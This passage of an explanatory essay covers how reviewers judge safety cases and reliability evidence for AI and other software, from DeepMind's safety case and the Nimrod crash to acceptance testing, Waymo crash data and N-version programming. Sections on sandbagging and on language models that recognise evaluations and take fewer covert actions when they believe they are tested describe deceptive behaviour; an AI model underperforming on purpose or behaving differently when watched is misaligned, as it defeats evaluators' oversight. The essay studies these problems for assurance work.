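The reviewers concentrated on the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind supported it with a short passage stating that ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software release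 at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

These examples are limited evidence because both were accidents, with nobody hiding anything, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. They still show that ordinary controls can miss a single disastrous change. A saboteur who makes a change that looks like an honest mistake may therefore need much less skill than DeepMind assumed, but DeepMind's comparison with human employees does not show how much less.

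The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. In one, they argued that the tests were too narrow to establish inability and that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In another, they argued that DeepMind had not described its human oversight and that comparing models with employees was weak, since a model works faster and produces more than people can check. In the third, they argued that tests of a product are never sufficient without evidence about the process and the organisation that produced it.

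Weighing the evidence was the least useful method. Two reviewers graded the test results on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's particular tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They gave no likelihood ratios, because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. The exercise made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they judged its outputs "not directly useful" and recommend it only if time permits. The team also skipped the check of external theories, because DeepMind had cited none, and the assessment of overall confidence, because too many defeaters were unanswered.

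The value of the rest of the structure is harder to judge. Before starting on it, each reviewer read the safety case alone and listed doubts, and together these lists contained many of the later findings. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. In six weeks of structured work, the reviewers did not return to a few significant points from the lists, including that a model may have an ability only in part. DeepMind had also identified many of the defeaters itself. The structured work turned general doubts into specific objections that a developer can answer, by tying them to particular boxes, but it may not have uncovered many new problems.

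Four person-months is also not a reliable estimate of the work such a review takes, partly because nobody knows how many flaws Barrett and colleagues missed. They spent some of that time reconstructing documents that DeepMind might have been able to provide. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

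On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot pipe. The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years before the accident. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had missed the main dangers, and he considered it the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

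When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed all along that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Anyone with access to the Nimrod could have inspected the pipe and the fuel couplings near it, but the people responsible had a safety case that seemed to make inspection unnecessary. British authorities had adopted safety cases partly to prevent this kind of behaviour. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recount that a government committee in the 1970s found that fixed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking.

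Critics argue that the safety case format itself encourages confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is and explain away the rest. The developer, who usually writes the safety case, also has money and schedules at stake. The bias is particularly dangerous when the component is a neural network that nobody can read, because inspecting it can't reveal an unexpected problem the way reading code or finding a hot pipe can.

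Defenders reply that a safety case written in good faith can still serve its purpose if someone else attacks it. Barrett and colleagues followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's advice and set out to show from DeepMind's safety case that the system was not safe to deploy. They also recommend that reviewers write down their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, or even each other's. A recorded search for defeaters should help too, but authors often leave it out. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which covers papers published between 2004 and 2024, reports that partial safety cases with no mention of defeaters were common.

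The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the attackers being willing and able to find the flaws. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case shows that a nominally independent adviser may contribute nothing.

### How many flaws reviewers notice

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their comments described genuine fallacies. One case was for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe. One of its claims was that there was sufficient evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of the four premises supporting this claim stated only that someone had specified various parts of the training.

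In this safety case, one reader found 15 fallacies and the other found 18, but only four were the same. All four were instances of one mistaken inference that occurred 15 times. The second reader marked it every time, while the first marked it four times and then ignored it. Counting that mistake once leaves 15 different flaws, of which the first reader found 12 and the second found 4.

They did slightly better on a safety case for European air traffic control as a whole, where both readers found four of the 14 fallacies reported. Both noticed that the case covered the safety of each region but not what happens when an aircraft passes from one to the next. In a safety case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, the first reader found three fallacies, one of which the pair later withdrew, and the second found none.

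The low overlap between the readers suggests that a single reader of a safety case will miss much of what a second would find. Porter and colleagues saw similarly low overlap among code reviewers at Lucent. However, the study was not designed to compare the readers, who knew some logic but were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste. Some of their disagreement may also be about what counts as a fallacy, since each found two cases of ambiguous or misleading language in the first document and none matched.

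Planted flaws give a more direct measure. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), three people judged 80 short arguments, most or all from online discussions, including eight fallacies planted by the researchers. They caught seven, seven and six, or 83 percent overall. The figure is rough because there were only eight flaws, and the task was much easier than reviewing a safety case. Each argument came with the type of reasoning it used and a question for testing that type. The reader of a 500-box safety case has to work out which question to ask at each box, and a mistake may only be visible when comparing two boxes many pages apart.

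### Numerical confidence scores

A regulator who has to approve or reject a system might prefer a single number for the strength of the argument, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Typically, an expert assigns a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these values up the tree to the top claim. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then looked for similar inputs that gave an implausible result, and found at least one for nine of the twelve. Only two of the techniques came with any empirical assessment. For most of the others, the proposers had offered little more than an example with a sensible-looking answer.

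This can happen with averaging, which some of the techniques use. Suppose a system has 20 hazards, and the developer is 99 percent confident of having controlled 19 of them but has done nothing to control the last. The average confidence is still 94 percent.

Adding up the doubts avoids this problem. If the top claim requires 20 smaller claims to be true, and each has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 20 percent, whether or not the doubts are related. One unsupported claim adds 100 percent and leaves no guaranteed confidence in the top claim. The method is sound but strict, because a large argument needs very small doubts about the smaller claims to leave much confidence in the top one. The doubt assigned to each smaller claim is also still a person's opinion.

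A counterexample does not prove that a technique is worse than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept that a flawed score might still be better on average than the alternatives, but say that only controlled experiments or historical studies could show this. Without such evidence, a score is useful mainly for finding the parts of an argument that its author trusts least.

### Whether AI safety cases meet the older standard

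In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this work uses the term "safety case" but omits most of the practice behind it. Advocates justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, but the record of those industries supports them only if they also adopt the industries' methods.

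Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers tend to write the safety argument around a finished model and rely on not having found dangerous behaviour. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Engineers identify hazards early and change the design to reduce them. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests in which engineers fire birds into it are only one step. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template in which evidence supports a claim directly, with no argument to explain why the evidence is sufficient. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in DeepMind's safety case.

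Others in AI safety doubt that safety cases are worth adopting. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues have objected that a developer needs only one compelling safety case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues answer that both objections describe safety cases done badly. They say a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development, and that military systems stay under review until they leave service.

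Following the safety-case practice of established industries more closely would fix the missing hazard lists and undefined terms in AI safety cases, but it would not by itself make reviewers read the cases critically. The Nimrod safety case came from an established industry with an experienced manufacturer, and it still became what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believe.

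OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, concedes that the company has not matched the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that this rigour is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. The company still wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This partly addresses the York complaint about timing, since the argument would have to exist while the developer can still change the model.

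According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require another team member to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The dissenter should be able to see the kind of internal evidence that Barrett and colleagues lacked, but works for the company whose training run is under review.

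## Statistical acceptance testing

The safety argument for the runway network relied on a report of 50,000 test landings without a failure. A reviewer can work out whether 50,000 is enough without understanding the network's weights, because the calculation treats each landing as a success or a failure, regardless of how the network produced it.

In a statistical acceptance test, the developer and the reviewer agree in advance on the number of trials and how many failures they will tolerate, usually none. The trials are a random sample of the demands the component will face in service. If the component passes, they conclude, with a stated level of confidence, that its probability of failure per demand is below a limit.

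Most software testing is meant to find bugs rather than to estimate how often a system will fail. Testers therefore pick the inputs most likely to cause trouble, such as an image of a runway at dusk with snow on one half. Images like these may be rare in service, so ten failures on them are weak evidence of how often the network will fail there.

Benchmark scores don't show how often a model will fail in real use. A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems, and developers compare models by the share they solve. Benchmark designers usually choose problems that are easy to mark or hard to solve, rather than typical of real use. Most benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare failures. Even if 1,000 problems were a fair sample of real use, a perfect score would only rule out, with 99 percent confidence, a failure probability above about 1 in 220.

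### The number of clean trials

Suppose the network fails on any one landing with probability p, and that one landing has no influence on the next. It then gets a landing right with probability 1 − p, and n landings in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer chooses a, the largest acceptable chance of passing a network whose failure probability is exactly at the limit. The test must be long enough that

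(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

The confidence level is 1 − a. For the runway network, p is 0.0001, and a is 0.01 for 99 percent confidence. This makes n 46,050 landings without a failure, so the developer's 50,000 would be enough. At 95 percent confidence, n is 29,956. When p is small, n is close to 4.6/p for 99 percent confidence and 3/p for 95 percent. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the same figures in a table for engineers and warn that many developers just want to plug in their operating hours and read off a result.

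The 99 percent figure means that a network exactly at the limit would have passed only 1 time in 100. It is not the probability that this network meets its target, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

A good network can easily fail the test. One that fails on average once in 100,000 landings, ten times better than the target, still has a 37 percent chance of at least one failure in 46,050 landings. A network would have to be about 90 times better than the target to pass 95 percent of the time.

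A plan that tolerates one failure is more forgiving, but the test has to be longer. The chance of zero or one failure at the limit must now be no more than a:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ a

Tolerating one failure takes about 66,400 landings, 44 percent more than the 46,050 needed when none is allowed. Tolerating two takes about 84,100. The team has to choose its plan before it sees any results. If it starts with the zero-failure plan and switches to the one-failure plan after seeing a failure, a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 1 percent to 1.6 percent. Retraining the network to remove the failure is a bigger setback, because the result is a new network and the landing count goes back to zero.

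An airliner that lands six times a day would need 21 years to make 46,050 landings. A fleet of 50 could make them in about five months, with the network processing camera images in the background while pilots landed as usual. An ordinary test programme could therefore check a target of 1 in 10,000.

### Failure rates too small to test

The same arithmetic rules out testing for the most dangerous functions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours on average. They calculated how long testers running several copies at once would expect to wait for the first failure.

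| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely run more than ten copies of such systems because they are so expensive.

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement helps less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, using data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times that estimate. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the rest may take extremely long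 to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the software for a long time again.

Testing faster than real time can shorten the testing, depending on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli's table assumes that the system receives ten inputs a second and that each takes a tenth of a second to test. If the system received one input a month and each test still took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. Flight controls need many inputs a second, so they gain nothing from this. Testing is easier to speed up for the runway network. It uses 600 images per landing, so a computer that processes 1,000 images a second would get through 46,050 recorded or simulated landings in under eight hours.

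In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier article and observe that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the simulator and the program that marks the results had become more important. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, and they think a universal one would be absurd because what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can afford.

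### What a clean record predicts

Airlines may care less about a limit on the failure probability than about what will happen next. In their 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini approached this question with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior distribution (a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is) and updates it as results arrive. For an observer who starts out with no useful information, the probability that a system will run for a further time t without failing, after a failure-free time t₀, is

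t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. After 46,050 clean landings, the next 46,050 have an even chance of also being clean, and the next 10,000 have an 82 percent chance. The 50-aircraft fleet would then have even odds of a failure within five months. These odds are consistent with the 99 percent confidence from the same test, because a network that only just meets its target would fail four or five times in 46,050 landings on average.

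An observer who has no prior information and wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure would first have to see it run that long without failure. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but most of the confidence then comes from those beliefs. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

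Prior beliefs could come from training records or a safety argument, as part of a larger case. Few reviewers could turn such evidence into a complete prior distribution, and a poor choice of prior may make the result far too optimistic. With conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011, reviewers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation finds which of the prior distributions that fit those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system.

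For example, a reviewer might be 75 percent sure that the runway network fails no more than once in 100,000 landings, and have no other opinion about its failure rate. The worst distribution consistent with this belief puts the 75 percent at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 25 percent just above 1 in 10,000, where the network barely misses its target and a test is least likely to catch it. Even with this distribution, about 38,900 clean landings give 99 percent confidence that the network meets its target. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to predictions. With the same beliefs and 46,050 clean landings, its formula gives at least an 88 percent chance that the next 10,000 landings will be clean.

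### When more clean tests mean less confidence

All of these results assume that the trials are independent, which a reviewer may reasonably doubt. For example, fifty landings at one airport on one clear morning are nearly the same test repeated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyzes the case where the reviewer is unsure whether the trials are independent.

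The model has a second unknown, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If the trials are independent, this equals the ordinary failure probability. At the other extreme it equals 1, and every trial has the same outcome as the first. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99 percent chance of passing the whole test, however long the test is. If the reviewer allows any chance of such clustering, the conservative confidence rises to a peak as failure-free trials accumulate, then falls towards zero.

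*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a version that needs only a few stated beliefs. The figures below come from applying it to the runway network with the same 75 percent belief as before. The last column adds a 5 percent belief that failures cluster.

| Clean landings | Confidence in the target if trials are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5 percent doubt |
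|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

Confidence falls because a long run without failures gives the reviewer reason to suspect the test. Even a network that failed only once in 100,000 landings would probably fail about three times in 300,000. If it hasn't failed at all, the landings may have been unusually easy, or the marking program may be missing failures. In this model, a few isolated failures can help because they are evidence against clustering. Confidence can then climb towards certainty as successes accumulate.

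Confidence also levels off instead of collapsing if the reviewer assigns a meaningful probability to the system having no faults. Doing so might be reasonable for a very simple reactor protection program, but it would be hard to defend for a network that interprets photographs.

These are worst cases. Real failures seldom cluster so perfectly that the first trial determines the results of all the others, so the last column does not predict how reliable the network will be. But it shows that a reviewer with a small doubt about independence cannot remove it by ordering more of the same tests. Checking the test itself is more useful. An engineer could plant flaws in the test by giving the marking program deliberately wrong runway positions, then see whether it reports them.

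### Whether the trials match the service

Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions for using the formula. They insist that the test inputs match the operational profile exactly. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records contain no such combination, since nobody would think it relevant. A customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures despite the millions of failure-free hours on record.

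A learned component can have the same weakness even if nobody designed it in. Suppose the runway network always fails on runways without painted numbers, and these make up 1 in 20,000 landings. This fault alone is within the target. There is a 10 percent chance that 46,050 test landings will include no such runway. If several busy airports then resurface their runways in one summer and the share rises to 1 in 1,000, the network will fail ten times as often as the target allows, even though its weights have not changed.

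A chatbot's users determine its operational profile, and they change their habits as they learn what it can do. Some users look for inputs that make it fail. The chatbot's average performance on random demands is weak evidence of how it will perform against those users.

The testers must also notice every failure. This is fairly easy for the runway network, because accurate satellite positioning can show where the aircraft was. If the marking program missed half of the failures at random, the reviewer could compensate by doubling the test to about 92,100 landings. But markers do not usually miss failures at random. When a language model writes a long technical answer, the errors a marker overlooks are mostly the ones that look right, and the marker will overlook similar errors in the next thousand trials.

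The component has to stay the same, too. A clean record applies to only one set of weights, so it no longer counts once the developer retrains the network, and language model developers release new versions every few months. Each trial should also start from the same state. A network that processes each image separately meets this condition once its weights are fixed, but an assistant that keeps notes between conversations does not. For such software, Ladkin and Littlewood count everything between one reset and the next as a single trial, which for an assistant could mean weeks of use.

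A program's hidden dependence on its surroundings can also invalidate the result. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

### Models that recognise a test

The formula also requires the component to behave in the test as it will in service. The spoiler function does, since it responds only to its sensors, but more elaborate software may not. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Programmers had written that software, so a reader with access to the code could have found the trick.

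Language models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming them to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models had to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into evaluations and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than people.

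More recent work suggests that the ability is widespread and growing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in every model, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on two since-replaced Anthropic models. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 detected a test 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. But the share of tests in which the model brought up the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. A reviewer who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

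A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were being evaluated, and could take more when the researchers removed that reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that changing a model's awareness of a test altered its behaviour, but that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard correction to test results.

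Suppose a model recognises 45.5 percent of its trials as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in testing is then little more than half its rate in service. If recognition were unrelated to a trial's difficulty, running 83 percent more trials would make up the difference. But tests for dangerous behaviour often involve high-stakes tasks that models rarely receive in service, which makes the tests easier to recognise. If a model recognises every trial on which it would otherwise fail, it can pass any number of trials.

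The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) offers a partial answer. If the tasks in the test have the same distribution as those in service, a task that makes the model suspicious during the test will also make it suspicious in service, so the result still carries over. This is a good reason to draw trials from recorded real use, which acceptance testing already requires. Sampling from real use does not remove clues that exist only in the test setup, such as a simulated company whose email system contains three messages, and it is hard to do for tasks that developers do not yet trust a model to perform.

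The runway network can behave differently in a test even though it has no concept of one. Simulated runways may have cleaner edges than real ones, which may make them easier for the network to process. The eight-hour simulated test is therefore weaker evidence than five months of recorded landings, even though both contain 46,050 trials.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars rely on learned components, and the failures that matter most are rare. Salako and Zhao use the 2013 American traffic death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as a benchmark. If each mile is one trial, a company needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles.

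Waymo has now covered almost that distance, mostly by running a taxi service. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That mileage does not settle the question about deaths, because the formula needs a count of deaths and Waymo's headline comparison groups them with serious injuries.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are common enough to count. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles, matched the human figures to the same locations and types of road and vehicle to make the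 comparison fair.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent).

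None of those crashes was fatal, but that is weak evidence of a lower rate of fatal crashes. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. A large drop in injuries makes a drop in deaths more likely, but fatal crashes may differ in kind from those that cause minor injuries.

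The results also varied by city. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure comes from just two crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. The study left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

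Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and most of these caused only property damage. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from California regulatory data that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. Having no occupants to injure is a real benefit to the public, but it makes the driving look better than it is.

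The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating that average means replacing typical drivers with Waymo's cars would probably reduce crashes on those streets, but it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo's software and service area have also changed over the years, so the mileage is an imperfect test of the version now on the road. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, then uses the crash record to check whether that decision was right.

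## Independent replication

The IIHS's separate count of crashes makes Waymo's injury figures easier to believe. It is a form of replication, in which someone other than the developer repeats part of the work and compares the results. A reviewer can judge a replication without being able to read the component, but has to know which part the outsider repeated.

### Three kinds of replication

An outsider can rerun the developer's test, design a new test of the same claim, or build the component again and compare the outputs of the two versions.

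The outsider reruns the test of the runway network by repeating the calculation with the weights, the 50,000 recorded landings and the marking program. This might show that the developer's report was about an earlier set of weights, or that someone left failures out of the count. The rerun reveals nothing new about the network, because fixed weights give the same positions for the same images. If the marking program missed a failure, it will miss it again. Rerunning a test is more informative for a language model, whose output is partly random, because a second run shows how much of the score was due to chance.

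For a new test, the outsider might record landings at other airports and measure the aircraft's true position with ground radar instead of satellites. Errors in the developer's images or marking program would then not affect the result. If the two tests disagree, someone has to find out whether the airports, the measurements or a mistake caused the disagreement. Even if the tests agree, both teams may have overlooked the same condition, such as runways without painted numbers.

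A second team rebuilds the component by training its own network from the same requirements. Engineers then run both networks on the same images and investigate every disagreement. They don't need to know the right answers beforehand, because if the two estimated positions differ by more than twice the tolerance, at least one must be wrong. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* describes an experiment on reactor protection software in which such comparisons found 31 of 33 faults. They found only 18 of 27 in a second experiment and 123 of 270 in a third. One reason may be that those two experiments counted a fault as found only if correct programs outvoted the faulty one.

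Rebuilding a component from the same requirements cannot reveal an error in those requirements. If the spoiler function's rule about both landing gears is wrong for crosswind landings, two programs that implement the rule correctly will give the same wrong result.

Engineers can also keep both versions in service. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

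The expected benefit is large. The runway network's target of 1 failure in 10,000 landings takes 46,050 clean landings to demonstrate. Suppose two teams build networks that each fail in 1 landing in 100, which takes only 459 clean landings each to show with the same confidence. If the networks failed independently, both would fail on the same landing only once in 10,000 landings, and if only one failed, their disagreement would alert the pilot.

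### Why separate versions fail together

This multiplication is valid only if a failure of one network doesn't make a failure of the other more likely. Networks built by teams that never communicate can still break this condition, because some landings are hard for any network. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the consequences at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Salako and Strigini (2013) restate and extend the result in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*

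Before a team has built its version, nobody knows which inputs the version will fail on. Let t(x) be the chance that it will fail on input x. If two teams work separately and by similar methods, the chance that both versions fail on x is t(x) × t(x). In service the input varies too, so the overall chance is the average of this product over the operational profile. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

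P(both fail) = E[t(X)²] = (E[t(X)])² + Var[t(X)]

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, when one version fails, the input was probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail as well.

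Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million. But the same inputs are hard for both versions, and on those inputs both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. They therefore fail together on 1 input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

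In every row of the table below, a single version fails on 1 input in 1,000. Only the concentration of the failures changes.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Two versions fail together | A majority of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 334,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
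| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Voting stops helping once half of all versions would fail on the hard inputs. Beyond that point it does harm, because the failing versions outvote the correct ones.

A project manager can try to do better by making the teams work differently. If the two development processes have their own difficulties, tA and tB, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[tA(X)] × E[tB(X)] + Cov[tA(X), tB(X)]

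The covariance can be negative. A network that relies on painted numbers will have trouble with bare runways, while one that relies on the runway's outline may have trouble with snow along the edges. If no landing is hard for both, they never fail together. Using a guard of a different design is an attempt to exploit this. But fog may be hard for both, and nobody can calculate the covariance from the design documents.

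Keeping the teams apart is not always best. Salako and Strigini point out that if one team finds an error in the specification, telling the other removes a likely cause of faults from both versions. But the message may also pass on the first team's view of how to solve the problem. Boeing said it did not use diverse application software on the 777 because isolation would hinder communication between developers.

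### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee's formula does not specify how much difficulty varies in real software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first large test of independence. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and uses 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition, for example, is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

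The students worked from the same specification without discussing it with each other, and chose their own algorithms. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program. The students' programs were good. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 1 input in 1,400, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

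If the programs failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would fail together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, which is 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

The shared faults were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault had occurred at both universities,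 so a common teacher does not explain them.

### The criticism and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used students on a small problem, tested the programs too little, and not followed the strict development process used at UCLA. In six flight-control programs written under that process, UCLA researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

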